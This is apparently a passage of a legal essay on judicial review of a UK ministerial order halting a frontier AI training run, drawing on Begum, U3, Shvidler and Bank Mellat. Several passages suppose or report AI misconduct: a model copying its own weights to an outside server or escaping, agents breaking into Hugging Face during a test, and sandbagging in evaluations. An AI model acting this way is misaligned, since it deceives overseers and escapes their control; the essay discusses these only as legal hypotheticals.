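The Supreme Court returned to the subject on 12 May 2025 in *U3 v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). U3 is the court's name for a British and Moroccan woman who lived in ISIL territory between 2014 and 2017. She lost her British citizenship in April 2017. Her children returned to Britain in 2019, and in 2020 the Home Secretary refused to let her join them. She said that a violent and controlling husband had taken her to Syria and that she had never supported ISIL.

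SIAC found that her husband had seriously abused her, and it thought her evidence strongly supported her claim that she had quickly become disillusioned with ISIL. But secret evidence cast doubt on that claim, so SIAC held that the Home Secretary could reasonably consider her a threat. Her lawyers told the Supreme Court that SIAC should have decided for itself whether she had probably aligned with ISIL. They argued that if SIAC found she had not, the Home Secretary should have had to reconsider.

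Lord Reed, writing for a unanimous court, disagreed. He borrowed an example from an earlier case about child abuse. Suppose that in 1940 the people responsible for air-raid warnings received five unconfirmed sightings of aircraft that might be enemy bombers. They could not say that any one sighting was probably of a bomber, but they would still be right to sound the alarm.

He applied this reasoning to a person who denied ever being in Syria. Even if SIAC thought she was probably telling the truth, her appeal could fail, because a significant possibility that she was a terrorist might justify the decision. She would win if the decision depended on her having been in Syria and SIAC saw no real possibility that she had been there.

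In the example order, the minister's evidence might be that someone or something copied part of the model's weights to an outside server. A judge might think a careless employee had probably done it. The court could still uphold the order if there was a real possibility that the model had done it, but the order would be very hard to defend if the access records ruled the model out.

In *U3*, SIAC also relied on the Home Secretary's security assessment when deciding a human rights claim. The refusal to let U3 return interfered with her children's right to family life, so SIAC had to decide for itself whether the refusal was proportionate. It considered the children's interests in detail and concluded that her return would, on balance, be best for them. But when it weighed those interests against the danger she posed, it used the Home Secretary's assessment of that danger instead of making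 its own, and it found the refusal proportionate. Her barrister had accepted that he was unlikely to succeed unless he first defeated that assessment. The Supreme Court approved SIAC's approach.

### Whether respect has become immunity

Critics of *Begum* think that this respect now comes close to protecting ministers from challenge altogether. *The Begum Legacy*, by Turner, described *U3* as restricting citizenship appeals still further. Others object to how little evidence can be enough to uphold a decision. The lawyer Ronnie Clancy, writing for Scottish Legal News, looked for the strongest public evidence that Begum was a threat and found her remark to a journalist that seeing a severed head in a bin "didn't faze me at all". He complained that nobody had tried to consider the interview as a whole. SIAC also saw secret evidence, so the public material may be incomplete, and people outside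 the closed hearing cannot tell how much is missing.

An older case supports the critics. In 2011 SIAC allowed an appeal by Katia Zatuliveter, a Russian who had worked for an MP and whom MI5 believed to be a spy, after concluding that she probably was not. In *Begum*, Lord Reed criticised SIAC for declining in that case to follow what *Rehman* said about the weight due to ministers. Today, a tribunal that thought she probably was not a spy would still have to dismiss her appeal if there was a real possibility that she was one and the rest of the evidence made deporting her reasonable.

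U3's lawyers put the objection in terms of the Convention. In *IR v United Kingdom* (2014) the European Court of Human Rights had approved SIAC's procedures, partly because it understood that SIAC decided for itself whether the minister's decision was correct. The lawyers argued that SIAC no longer did so after *Begum*. Lord Reed answered that the Convention requires an independent body that can intervene when a security assessment has no reasonable basis in the facts, and that SIAC can still do that. In his view, the Convention did not require SIAC to replace the minister's judgement with its own. Khan, in *Supreme Court*, considered this the main result of *U3*.

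Lord Reed was right that *Begum* left courts to decide for themselves whether a Convention right has been breached, but this does not fully answer the practical complaint. That power helps most when the dispute is about something other than the size of the threat, as it was in the Belmarsh case. If the whole dispute is about whether someone is dangerous, the court still makes its own decision about rights, but bases it on an assessment of danger that it has not made independently.

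The High Court has also cited *Begum* outside citizenship law, in *Attorney General v BBC* (2022), a case about whether the BBC could identify a man alleged to be an MI5 agent. According to the legal database vLex, the court relied on *Begum* for the weight due to government assessments of national security, particularly those involving predictions. The judge stopped the BBC from identifying the man but allowed it to report the story.

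### Which half of *Begum* would govern a halt order

If the company argued that the model was safe, or that the minister had exaggerated the risk, the court would review the minister's assessment only on the limited grounds in *Begum*. But the court would have to decide for itself any claim that the order breached the company's right to its possessions under A1P1.

A company with a laboratory and a data centre in the UK would have one clear advantage over Begum, because it would be within the reach of the Convention. Begum was in Syria, outside that reach for most purposes, and U3 could rely only on her children's rights. Courts still enforce this limit. Howarth (2026), in *When a nationality decision is beyond the Convention’s reach*, describes a Court of Appeal ruling that a woman in the United Arab Emirates could not use the Convention to challenge sex discrimination in British nationality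 law.

The company would be worse off in one respect in the Administrative Court than in SIAC. During a SIAC appeal, officials keep the security assessment up to date and take account of the appellant's evidence, and SIAC can consider facts that emerged after the decision. A judge in an ordinary judicial review looks mainly at what the minister knew at the time, so tests that the company ran a week after the order might not help it show that the minister had acted irrationally. But the judge would normally quash the order if the minister had overlooked something important already in the file.

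The human rights part of *Begum* would apply even if the minister called the danger a threat to national security. If the minister used emergency regulations and had to call the danger a threat to human welfare, the court would still give the minister considerable deference, since the judges in *Dolan* deferred heavily to ministers on public health.

Even on A1P1, the judge would probably accept the minister's forecast if it had a rational basis, as SIAC did when it weighed the rights of U3's children. The judge would also give weight to the minister's view that a milder order would fail, because Lord Reed included the effectiveness of other measures among the matters that call for respect. The company should therefore rely on facts that do not require the judge to predict what the model will do, such as the order's cost to the company and any gaps in the official reasoning like those that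 decided the Scottish churches case. If it argued only that its model was safe, it would probably lose under both halves of *Begum*.

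## Whether the reasons for deference hold for AI

The first judge to hear a challenge to a halt order would have to decide whether the usual reasons for deferring to ministers on national security apply to a forecast about software. Both sides would argue as much about what the law should be as about what it is.

### Why a judge might trust a minister

Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment in *Carlile*, disliked the word "deference" because it suggested cringing before a superior. He thought judges gave weight to a minister's view because the constitution leaves some decisions to ministers, and because on some subjects a minister's judgement is good evidence, as the Foreign Office's was on Iran.

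The legal scholar Aileen Kavanagh sees deference to expertise as a rational response to uncertainty. If a judge cannot tell which side is right, it makes sense to favour the side more likely to be right. Lord Hoffmann added in his postscript to *Rehman* that failures of national security can do great harm, so a judge should hesitate before overruling a minister who is trying to prevent one.

Richard Ekins, an Oxford law professor who has led the Judicial Power Project at the think tank Policy Exchange, is more concerned with democracy and objects to judges deciding political questions. How much danger the public should accept in return for better AI seems to be such a question, and voters can remove a minister who answers it badly.

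Other reasons for deference concern the limits of courts. *Institutional Approaches to Judicial Restraint* (King, 2008) discusses theories that stress judges' fallibility and the effects a ruling can have on people outside the case. A judge sees one dispute at a time, while a minister can consider every AI laboratory in the country and negotiations with other governments.

The Supreme Court accepted several of these reasons in *Shvidler* (2025). After Russia invaded Ukraine, ministers froze the businessman Eugene Shvidler's worldwide assets and detained a boat owned by a company, Dalston Projects. Both challenged the sanctions as disproportionate. The majority upheld them, saying that the government had special constitutional responsibilities for responding to the invasion and was better placed to judge whether sanctions would help. According to Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s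 judgment in Shvidler* (2025), the majority also said that the respect due to ministers depends on the right at stake, how far the government interferes with it, and how well placed the court is to decide, given its expertise and democratic accountability.

### Whether expertise counts twice

The Cambridge legal theorist T. R. S. Allan argues in *Human Rights and Judicial Review* (2006) that deference should not be a separate step in a judge's reasoning. Suppose the AI Security Institute tells the court that a model tried to copy its own weights and explains how it ran the test. If the judge finds the explanation convincing, the Institute's expertise has already helped the minister, and adding more weight because the Institute is expert would count that expertise twice. If the explanation is unconvincing, Allan would not let the Institute's reputation make up for that.

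In *Deference, expertise and information-gathering powers*, Chan replies that expertise can enter a judge's reasoning in two ways, illustrating them with two House of Lords cases. One was about loyalist violence against children walking to school in Belfast. The police showed that ordinary crowd tactics had already backfired and that the layout of the area made arrests difficult. This persuaded the judges that a negotiated settlement was necessary. Allan would not object, because the police won on the strength of their explanation.

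Her other example is the Belmarsh case. Lord Bingham had misgivings about whether there was an emergency threatening the life of the nation, and Lord Scott had "very great doubt". They still accepted the government's view, partly because they thought the government was generally better at such predictions. Allan would not let judges give the government's view extra weight for that reason. Chan would, but only if the judge remained unsure after considering the arguments. She compares this to a trial in which two expert witnesses seem equally convincing and the judge prefers the one with more experience.

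Chan's reply to Allan is persuasive, but it supports less deference than ministers usually ask for. She argues that general expertise should at least settle a close case, which does not show that it should rescue a weak one. She also thinks the government must prove that it has the expertise it claims, and that courts should look at its record, including failures such as the intelligence on Iraq. A minister making a new kind of order about a new technology would have almost no record to show.

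### Elections and reasons

The public lawyer Jeffrey Jowell accepts that courts may defer to superior knowledge, but he does not think they should defer to ministers or Parliament merely because voters elected them. Parliament itself told the courts to protect Convention rights, and those rights would mean little if winning an election were enough to override them. Lord Steyn, a former Law Lord, took a similar view and criticised Lord Hoffmann for suggesting that the law reserves some decisions about rights to the elected branches.

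Supporters of the Judicial Power Project tend to suspect that people who argue like this think judges know best. Hickey's *Legitimacy—not Justice—and the Case for Judicial Review* examines that accusation and looks for a defence of judicial review in the legitimacy of the state's authority. Legitimacy matters for a halt order because a company that has lost the use of its laboratory has more reason to accept the order if a judge independent of the minister has checked it, even if the judge knows less about AI than the minister's advisers.

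Lord Leggatt, dissenting in *Shvidler*, made a related argument that judges were better suited than ministers to decide whether a public benefit justified overriding someone's rights. He reasoned that judges are independent, must give reasons that stand up in public, and have a special responsibility for individual liberty, whereas ministers naturally favour the collective interest. In his view, a court that left this question to the minister would be abdicating its job.

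Public Law for Everyone considers that unfair to the majority, who said that the court must make its own assessment and only give weight to the government's view. That is a reasonable account of what the majority said, but Lord Leggatt's concern remains, because a judge can give so much weight to the minister's view that the court's own assessment hardly matters.

David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher in Toronto, offers a way to tell when this has happened by distinguishing between submitting to a decision and respecting it. A judge who submits accepts the decision because of who made it, while a respectful judge reads the reasons closely and asks whether they can justify it. If the minister explained in the file why locking the weights would not be enough, the judge should take that explanation seriously, even if the judge would have chosen a different one. If the minister gave no explanation,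 the judge would have no reasoning on that point to respect.

Dyzenhaus would have courts consider reasons that a decision-maker could have offered as well as those it did offer. This part of his approach could help ministers too much, because government lawyers could defend a badly reasoned halt with a better argument they thought of a month later. British judges have become wary of late reasons, and they should stay wary in a case about a new power.

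Jowell and Lord Steyn seem right that an election does not make a minister's facts more reliable, and this applies to facts about AI. But they give elections too little weight when the facts are agreed and the question is how much risk to accept. If everyone accepted that a training run had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, no expertise would help a judge decide whether that was too high. A minister who answers to Parliament has a better claim than a judge to make that choice, and the claim is stronger if Parliament has debated and approved the order.

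### Who knows most about the model

In a terrorism case, MI5 usually has informants, intercepted messages and help from foreign agencies that the person challenging the decision cannot match. In an AI case, the developer chose the data, trained the model and has records of its experiments. Its engineers have probably spent months working with a system that officials have tested for only a few weeks.

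However, the comparison favours the developer less than it seems to. Shamima Begum knew more than MI5 about her own intentions, but a court could hardly rely on her word alone, because she had an obvious reason to deny being dangerous. A company that has invested hundreds of millions of pounds in a model also has an obvious reason to call it safe. The developer's superior knowledge should help its case only to the extent that the developer lets someone else check what it knows.

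A developer may also be unable to predict what its own model will do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test that OpenAI was running. The House of Lords Library briefing also describes "sandbagging", in which a system might deliberately do badly in tests to hide what it can do. If that happened, clean test results from the developer or the Institute would be weak evidence of safety.

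The state's best claim to expertise is the AI Security Institute. One of its teams designs and tests ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, such as having people review behaviour that an automated monitor has flagged. Another funds research into making systems act as their users intend. The Institute also works with several leading developers, so it may notice that one company's model behaves differently from the others, which a single developer probably couldn't do.

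In October 2026 the Cabinet Office acknowledged that responding to a major incident involving AI agents would require "new expertise and capabilities". If a company quoted this in court, the minister could fairly answer that the statement was about managing incidents and that the Institute was already experienced in testing models. But it would still be harder to argue that the government knew best how to contain a dangerous system.

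The minister might also halt training after the Institute had advised that it was safe to continue under closer supervision. Lord Sumption's point about evidence would then favour the company, because the people with the knowledge did not support the halt. But the Supreme Court has given ministers the final decision within government. *Legacy Issues* (Deb, Murray and Tan, 2025) describes a case about an inquest in Northern Ireland in which the Chief Constable thought a court should resolve differences between public authorities over national security. The Supreme Court held that the authorities should first try to agree, and that if they could not, the Northern Ireland Secretary, who had primary responsibility, must make the assessment. It based this on his political and democratic authority as well as his institutional competence.

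A minister could use that ruling to show who had the power to decide, but not to show expertise in AI. The judge should still ask why the minister had departed from the advice, and should accept political reasons only on political questions. A minister's refusal to run a risk that the Institute considers acceptable would deserve some respect, but a claim that the Institute had misread its own test would need evidence.

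A specialist regulator would have a stronger claim to deference than either a minister or a developer. It could demand information, would have no investment in the model and, after some years, would have a record of similar decisions that a court could examine. Britain has no such regulator for frontier AI. The government accepted in January 2025 that the Institute should become a statutory body. That could make it more independent, but if it only tested models, it would still have no record of deciding when to stop them.

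### How a judge handled the science of tobacco packaging

Courts already review government decisions that rest on contested science. In *British American Tobacco* (2016), the High Court considered regulations that removed most of the branding from cigarette packets. The world's largest tobacco companies challenged the regulations on 17 grounds and relied on 25 expert reports, while the government relied on five. Mr Justice Green rejected all 17 grounds, and the Court of Appeal upheld the regulations that November (Litigation Letter, *Court of Appeal upholds tobacco packaging regulations*).

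Nobody disputed that smoking kills, but the experts disagreed about whether plain packets would reduce smoking. The companies argued that without attractive branding, smokers would switch to cheaper cigarettes and smoke more of them. Their statistical analysis of Australia, which had introduced plain packets in 2012, suggested that consumption had risen by about 2%, while the government's suggested that it had fallen by between 1% and 3%. The judge had some background in economics but found that he could not settle many of the technical disputes, which he saw as reasonable disagreements between experts.

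He first assessed the government's evidence without giving it extra weight because of who had made the decision, and he found it sufficient. That evidence included decades of research on how people respond to advertising. He considered the reasons for giving the government more latitude, such as scientific uncertainty, the importance of public health and Parliament's approval of the regulations, only after reaching that conclusion, and they reinforced it.

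A judge reviewing a halt order could do the same. This would answer most of Allan's objection, because everyone could see whether the minister had won on the evidence or only because the court deferred. It would also make an appeal easier, since the higher court would know which part of the reasoning to examine.

The judge criticised the companies' evidence, much of which nobody could verify. Their experts had mostly ignored the companies' internal documents, though these would probably have included sales forecasts for Australia. He mentioned a public statement by Imperial Tobacco's chief executive that the Australian market had declined by roughly 2% to 3%, which was close to the government's figure. An AI developer should expect similar suspicion if it hires eminent professors to say that its model is safe but does not show them its own alarming test results. If it gave the Institute those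 results along with the good ones, a judge would have much less reason to prefer the minister's view.

He also said that deference weakens when a court has to consider evidence that the decision-maker never saw. This could help a developer in a fast-moving field like AI. If new tests three weeks into the order explained the behaviour that had worried the Institute, and the minister had not considered them, the judge would have no ministerial view of those tests to defer to. But the duty to consider such recent evidence came partly from EU law, so a court today might apply it less strictly.

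The government had other advantages in the tobacco case. A World Health Organization treaty with 180 parties supported plain packaging, and the regulations required periodic reviews. There is no comparable consensus on loss of control over AI. According to the House of Lords Library, experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. Mr Justice Green held that scientific uncertainty broadens a government's discretion, but the uncertainty in his case was about whether a remedy would reduce a known harm. With frontier AI, it is also uncertain whether the harm will happen.

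That difference should change which reason for deference a minister relies on. When the leading experts disagree about the basic danger, the government cannot easily claim special knowledge of it, and would do better to argue that waiting to find out could be disastrous.

### What precaution can justify

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a month's halt costs a company £50 million and that an escaped model would do £500 billion of damage. On these costs alone, the halt is worthwhile even if it reduces the chance of escape by only one in 10,000. The case for stopping is stronger still if the damage cannot be reversed, because the company can restart its chips next month but it may be impossible to recall a model that has copied itself around the world.

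This argument could justify halting almost any frontier project for almost any length of time if a court let the minister simply assume a change of one in 10,000 in the probability of an event that has never happened. Nobody can measure such a change. Lord Leggatt would object more fundamentally that rights exist to limit what the state may do to someone for the general good, so a large enough public benefit should not automatically override them.

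Courts can limit the precautionary argument by asking for evidence about the particular model. In *Shvidler*, Lord Leggatt dismissed the government's reasons for sanctioning Shvidler himself as "no more than armchair theories", as quoted in the International Compliance Association's *Shvidler and the rise of unqualified deference*. He was alone on that point, but his concern would be stronger in an AI case. A theory about how AI systems in general might escape applies equally to every leading laboratory, so it cannot explain why the minister stopped one in particular.

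A judge should also ask how much the halt would reduce the danger if foreign competitors kept training similar models. The minister would have a much better case if the British model had shown a dangerous behaviour that the foreign models had not.

A mistaken halt can also do harm beyond the company's financial losses. The example order suspends related research, which might include work on controlling the model. If the engineers doing that work moved to a laboratory abroad, the minister would have made the danger harder to manage and put it beyond the reach of British law. Precaution is therefore a good reason to lock the weights and pause the training run, but a weak reason to stop all related research.

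The balance also shifts against the order as time passes. The company's loss from the first 30 days is mostly temporary. After six months, competitors may have overtaken the model and left it worth little, so the company's loss would be permanent too. By then the Institute would also have had time to run better tests, so the minister would find it harder to plead ignorance.

### How much deference an AI case deserves

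A minister's view of how much danger the public should accept deserves considerable weight, especially if Parliament has approved the order after seeing more than a summary. A court should also be slow to interfere with a short first halt when the Institute has found something alarming in the model. Both conclusions hold despite the critics' objections because they rest on accountability and the risk of irreversible harm, not on a belief that ministers understand AI better than its developers.

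Courts should defer less to claims about what the model did. A judge should treat the Institute's test results as expert evidence and compare them with the developer's, letting the Institute's experience decide the matter only if the two remain close. That courts see one case at a time is a weak reason for deference here, since a halt order against one company is mostly about one model. It would be a stronger reason if ministers had stopped every frontier laboratory at once, because a ruling for one company could then undo a policy for the whole industry.

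A court today would probably defer more than this. Under *Begum*, a judge must respect the minister's view of whether milder measures would work, and the *Shvidler* majority gave ministers wide latitude on every part of the proportionality test. McCormick (2026), in *Monitoring the Judiciary*, cites Lewis Graham's finding that the Supreme Court was becoming more restrained in public law cases generally.

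But the company could accept *Shvidler* and still argue that the government has yet to show it is better placed than the court to decide on frontier AI. The majority in that case said that the respect due to ministers depends partly on which of the two is better placed to decide, and had no doubt that on Russia it was the government.

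## Convention rights and the proportionality test

How far a judge defers to the minister depends partly on the right at stake, so the company's lawyers would have to choose which Convention rights to rely on. The right to property is the safest choice, because the order plainly stops the company from using things it owns. A judge would give more weight to freedom of expression, but the company might fail to show that training a model is expression.

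### Companies as claimants

Under section 7 of the Human Rights Act, only a "victim" of an unlawful act can bring a claim. Companies can be victims, and A1P1 expressly protects "every natural or legal person". A foreign company can also claim if the government acts against its property or business in the UK.

Shareholders are in a weaker position. In *Agrotexim v Greece* (1995) the European Court of Human Rights held that they cannot normally claim for harm to a company that is able to sue for itself. An investor who lost money because of a halt order would normally have to rely on the developer to bring a claim.

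### Weights, chips and future profits

A1P1 protects possessions that someone already has. The company's chips obviously qualify, and so do many of its contracts. *Breyer* (2015) concerned solar power installers who lost work when ministers proposed to cut a subsidy early. The Court of Appeal treated the contracts the firms had already entered into as possessions, but not the ones they still hoped to win.

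Model weights are less straightforward, because English law has traditionally not treated pure information as property. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that a digital thing can be property even if it fits neither traditional category, but leaves the courts to decide which digital things qualify. The company probably does not need to show that weights are property in English law, because "possessions" has its own, wider meaning under the Convention. In *Veolia* (2010) the Court of Appeal was willing to treat a waste company's confidential commercial information as a possession. Weights that a developer has paid heavily to produce and keeps secret should qualify too.

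Article 1 of Protocol 1 (A1P1) does not protect future profits. After the UK banned handguns in 1997, a firearms distributor complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the damage to its business. The court held in *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd v United Kingdom* (2000) that A1P1 did not cover the part of the claim that was really about lost future income.

Goodwill, the value of a firm's reputation and customers, falls somewhere between a possession and an expectation of future income. Courts accept that it can be a possession if the firm could sell it. But buyers usually price goodwill by estimating future profits, so a loss of goodwill can be hard to distinguish from a loss of future income. Suppose the company has signed a £20 million contract to supply the new model to a bank and hopes to earn another £200 million from the model in its first year. Only the signed contract is a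 possession. The company might strengthen its case by showing that existing customers were leaving because of the halt, since that would damage goodwill it already had.

### Control of use or taking

The state must normally pay compensation reasonably related to the value of any property it takes. It can often control how an owner uses property without paying compensation, although courts still consider compensation when deciding whether the control is proportionate.

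The example order, like the lockdown rules in *Dolan*, only controls the use of property. If officials deleted the weights, that would be a taking, which would be very hard to justify without compensation.

Repeated renewals could also become unlawful even if the government never took the property. In *Sporrong and Lönnroth v Sweden* (1982), the city of Stockholm had permission to expropriate two properties, for 23 years in one case and eight in the other, and the owners could not build on them. The Strasbourg court held that Sweden had not taken the properties, because the owners could still use and sell them. But it found a breach of A1P1 because the owners had borne an excessive burden with no way to shorten the wait or obtain compensation. A developer whose weights had become obsolete during a long series of renewals could make a similar argument, though the argument would be weak in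 the first month of an order.

### Whether training a model is expression

Article 10 protects the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas". No UK court has decided whether that covers training an AI model or publishing its weights.

A court would probably not treat an order to stop a training run as a restriction on speech, since the minister is worried about what the model might do and is not objecting to any opinion. A company training a model in private also does not impart anything to anyone. The company could reply that Article 10 protects some of the work that comes before publication, such as a journalist's research, and that a language model exists to produce text. But a printing press also exists to produce text, and a safety order that stops a press because it might catch fire is not normally a restriction on speech.

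Publishing weights is closer to expression, because other people can download, study and modify them. The nearest Strasbourg case is *Neij and Sunde Kolmisoppi v Sweden* (2013), which concerned the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay. The court accepted that running a service through which others exchanged information came within Article 10, but it rejected the complaint because Sweden had good reason to convict the applicants of helping people to infringe copyright. A developer who wanted to release weights might likewise establish that Article 10 applied and then lose, since the article allows restrictions for national security and public safety.

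The ban on related research is the part of the example order most likely to restrict expression. Academic researchers have strong Article 10 rights to publish their findings. If the order stopped the company's engineers from publishing a paper on why the model had misbehaved, the minister would need a convincing reason, for example that the paper included instructions that would help someone reproduce the behaviour. A sensible drafter would state expressly that the order did not stop anyone discussing the model or criticising the halt.

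### A fair hearing

Article 6 gives everyone the right to a fair hearing by an independent tribunal when their "civil rights and obligations" are being decided. A company's right to use its property is a civil right. This gives a developer a protection that people in deportation and citizenship cases lack, because the Strasbourg court does not treat decisions about immigration status as determining civil rights.

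The minister who makes a halt order is not independent, but this does not by itself breach Article 6. In *Alconbury* (2001), a case about ministers deciding planning disputes, the House of Lords held that judicial review gave enough protection even though the judge could not reconsider the merits of each development. The government would argue that the same applies to a halt order. The company could answer that planning decisions are mostly about policy, whereas the halt depends on a disputed fact about what its model did, which the judge should examine closely.

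The government cannot avoid Article 6 just by invoking national security. In *Tinnelly v United Kingdom* (1998), a demolition firm in Northern Ireland alleged that it had lost a contract because of religious or political discrimination. The Northern Ireland Secretary certified that the decision had protected national security or public safety, which under the legislation ended the firm's claim. The European Court of Human Rights held that this disproportionately restricted the firm's access to a court. A new AI Act that let a minister end a developer's case with a certificate would probably breach Article 6 for the same reason.

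### The state's duty to protect life

The government could also rely on Article 2 of the Convention, which protects the right to life and sometimes obliges the state to act against dangers created by private people. *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a teacher who shot a pupil and killed the boy's father. The Strasbourg court said that the authorities must take reasonable steps once they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life, but it found that the police had not breached this duty.

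The duty to regulate dangerous activities suits AI better because it does not require the authorities to know who will be hurt. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the Strasbourg court held that states must regulate such activities and take practical measures to protect the people at risk. The case arose from a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in 1993, which buried nearby homes and killed 39 people two years after experts had warned the authorities about the methane. In *Cannavacciuolo v Italy* (2025), about illegal dumping and burning of waste near Naples, the court added that Italy could not excuse its inaction by pointing to scientific uncertainty about the exact effects on health.

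A minister could cite these cases to argue that preventing an escape is part of the state's duty under the Convention. This would strengthen the government's case when the court weighs the order against the company's property rights. But the methane was already there and scientists knew it could explode, whereas experts still disagree about whether a model could escape and kill anyone. Article 2 does not resolve that disagreement or give ministers any new powers.

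Someone who feared the model might try to use Article 2 to force a reluctant minister to stop it. They would probably fail on the current evidence. Even where Article 2 requires action, the Strasbourg court usually lets the state choose the means, and the government could say it had chosen testing by the AI Security Institute.

### Four questions

Once the company has shown that an order limits one of its rights, the government has to justify the limit. For A1P1 and Article 10, British judges generally use the four questions that Lord Sumption set out in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013):

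1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and that aim?
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the person's rights and the interests of the community, given the answers so far and how severe its effects are?

Lord Reed disagreed with Lord Sumption about who should win, but he gave a fuller account of the test. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) bases its guide on his account, and Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles* notes that the account also reflects the majority's view. Lord Reed made two refinements that would matter in an AI case.

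A milder measure counts against the government only if it would not unacceptably compromise the order's aim. The company might propose continuing training under an inspector's supervision, but this would not help its case if the model could escape within seconds while the inspector was off duty.

In the final balancing stage, the court gives weight to the aim only to the extent that the measure would achieve it. Preventing a disaster is an extremely important aim, but an order that hardly reduced the chance of one should not be weighed as if it would prevent it. The judge therefore has a legal reason to ask what difference stopping one laboratory would make.

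The minister would easily answer the first question for the example order, and would usually be able to answer the second. The company's best arguments are on the third and fourth questions.

### The bank that the Treasury singled out

The UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013) is the best precedent for a developer. Bank Mellat was a large Iranian commercial bank with business in London. The Treasury believed it had connections with Iran's nuclear programme, and on 9 October 2009 used the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 to direct every financial firm in the UK to stop dealing with it. Parliament approved the order containing the direction. The bank lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal but won in the Supreme Court, where nine judges heard the case.

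Lord Sumption said that the possible consequences of nuclear proliferation were "quite serious enough to justify a precautionary approach" (UK Human Rights Blog (2013)), and that the court should not take over the decision from ministers. He still held the direction unlawful because the Treasury's reason for it did not explain why the Treasury had chosen this bank.

The reason was that an Iranian bank could help the nuclear programme by financing its purchases, perhaps without knowing it. But this was a risk of international banking in general, and the Treasury had let Iranian banks that posed just as much risk keep their access to the UK market. Lord Sumption called the direction "irrational in its incidence" and thought it disproportionate to anything it could achieve. In terms of the four questions, a direction against one bank would do little to achieve its aim if the programme could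 use another.

Four judges disagreed. Lord Reed thought that the Treasury could start with a bank that had already provided services to companies involved in the programme, and did not have to close every route at once. This view is reasonable, because governments often have to deal with a problem one part at a time, and a judge who insists on a complete solution may stop them from making any progress. But the Treasury should then have been able to explain why it started with that bank.

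The bank also complained that the Treasury had not warned it. It won on this point by six to three, compared with five to four on proportionality, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment*. Lord Sumption thought fairness obviously required a warning. The Treasury had aimed the measure at identifiable companies, knowing it would seriously damage their business. It could easily have consulted the bank, which was especially well placed to answer the factual allegations that made up most of the Treasury's case. The bank's right to go to court afterwards did not make up for the lack of a hearing beforehand.

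Nearly all of this would apply to a halt order against one developer. The company is easy to identify and contact, the order would seriously damage its business, and it knows more than anyone about how its model behaved. The minister might reply, as the government did in the GCHQ case, that a warning would be dangerous. But a judge would want to know why the minister had not instead locked the weights at once and given the company two or three days to respond before deciding on the longer ban.

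Arguing that it was singled out carries a risk for a developer, because a minister can respond by extending the order to its rivals. In November 2011, while Bank Mellat's case was still going through the courts, the Treasury ordered UK financial firms to stop dealing with every bank in Iran. A wider order against AI developers might stop the rivals' training too, without allowing the first developer to resume its own.

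### The sanctions cases

The 2025 sanctions cases show that a court can treat singling out a target differently when the measure is part of a larger campaign. *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects* (Zybutz, 2025) describes the cases as a test case for the UK's sanctions against Russia.

Ministers froze Shvidler's assets in March 2022 because he was a long-standing business associate of the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich and had been a director of the steel and mining company Evraz. The same month, they detained Dalston Projects' luxury yacht, the Phi, in London's docklands. Its ultimate owner was a Russian businessman who was not under sanctions.

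Both argued that these measures could not affect the war. The Supreme Court majority accepted that no single freeze was likely to do so, but reasoned that sanctions work through their combined effect, and that the government could hardly ever use them if it had to prove that each one made a difference. The majority also accepted that sanctions may need to be severe and open-ended to work.

Lord Leggatt dissented only in Shvidler's appeal, as Mondaq's *Supreme Court decides on the correct standard of review for proportionality* explains. He did not think that indefinitely freezing the property of a British citizen who had done nothing unlawful would contribute anything real to ending the war. Detaining the yacht in the other appeal was much less drastic, since it deprived the owner of one luxury and left him free to spend the rest of his money. Public Law for Everyone compared Lord Leggatt's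 dissent to Lord Atkin's in *Liversidge v Anderson*.

A minister who stopped a single laboratory could not easily use the majority's reasoning about combined effect, and would have to justify the halt by what it achieved alone. The reasoning would fit much better if the minister stopped every frontier laboratory in Britain as part of an international agreement. Each company could say that its model posed little danger, and the minister could answer that the agreement would collapse if every government made exceptions for its own companies.

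The majority in Shvidler's case also held that in cases of major social or political significance, an appeal court can decide proportionality afresh instead of only checking the first judge's reasoning for errors. A challenge to a halt order would almost certainly be significant enough. A developer that persuaded the High Court would therefore have to persuade the Court of Appeal as well, and a careful first judgment would protect the developer less than before.

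### Orders to sell a company

Challenges under the National Security and Investment Act are in one way the closest cases to a halt order, because they involve ministers giving orders to technology businesses. The government won both challenges that had reached a full judgment by the end of 2025.

L1T FM Holdings, part of the investment group LetterOne, owned Upp, a start-up building a fibre broadband network in the east of England. On 19 December 2022 the Business Secretary ordered L1T to sell all of Upp because of the security risk from its ultimate owners. LetterOne's founders included Russian billionaires whom the UK had sanctioned that year. The claimants asked the High Court to quash the order and award damages (*LetterOne v SSBEIS*, 2024). According to 5 Essex Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster’s decision* (2025), this was the first judicial review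 under the National Security and Investment Act 2021 to reach judgment.

The High Court found the order fair and proportionate. On appeal, L1T argued that A1P1 entitled it to the full market value of what it lost in the forced sale. The Court of Appeal rejected this on 28 November 2025 and confirmed that ministers have wide discretion under the Act. CMS's *UK Court of Appeal rules no right to full compensation* concludes that investors bear the risk of heavy losses when ministers force a sale on national security grounds.

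L1T had to give up its business permanently and still was not entitled to full compensation. A developer that keeps its model weights and loses a month of work would therefore find it hard to argue that a halt is disproportionate merely because the government offers no money. It could point out that L1T received the proceeds of the sale, whereas a halted company receives nothing while it continues to pay for its data centre.

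The other case concerned FTDI Holding, a Chinese-owned company that ministers had ordered to sell its majority stake in a Glasgow chip designer. Zar reports in *Procedural flaw under the National Security and Investment Act regime* that the Divisional Court dismissed the challenge in 2025 even though it found a procedural flaw. A developer challenging an order may therefore fail even if it proves such a flaw.

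Unlike Bank Mellat, both claimants had a chance to put their case, because the parties to an acquisition can do so while ministers are assessing it. If a minister made a halt order under a new Act with a similar process, the company would have little room to argue that it had not been heard. The risk was also specific to these owners, because another owner could run the same broadband network without it. A minister would need an equally specific reason to stop one AI model.

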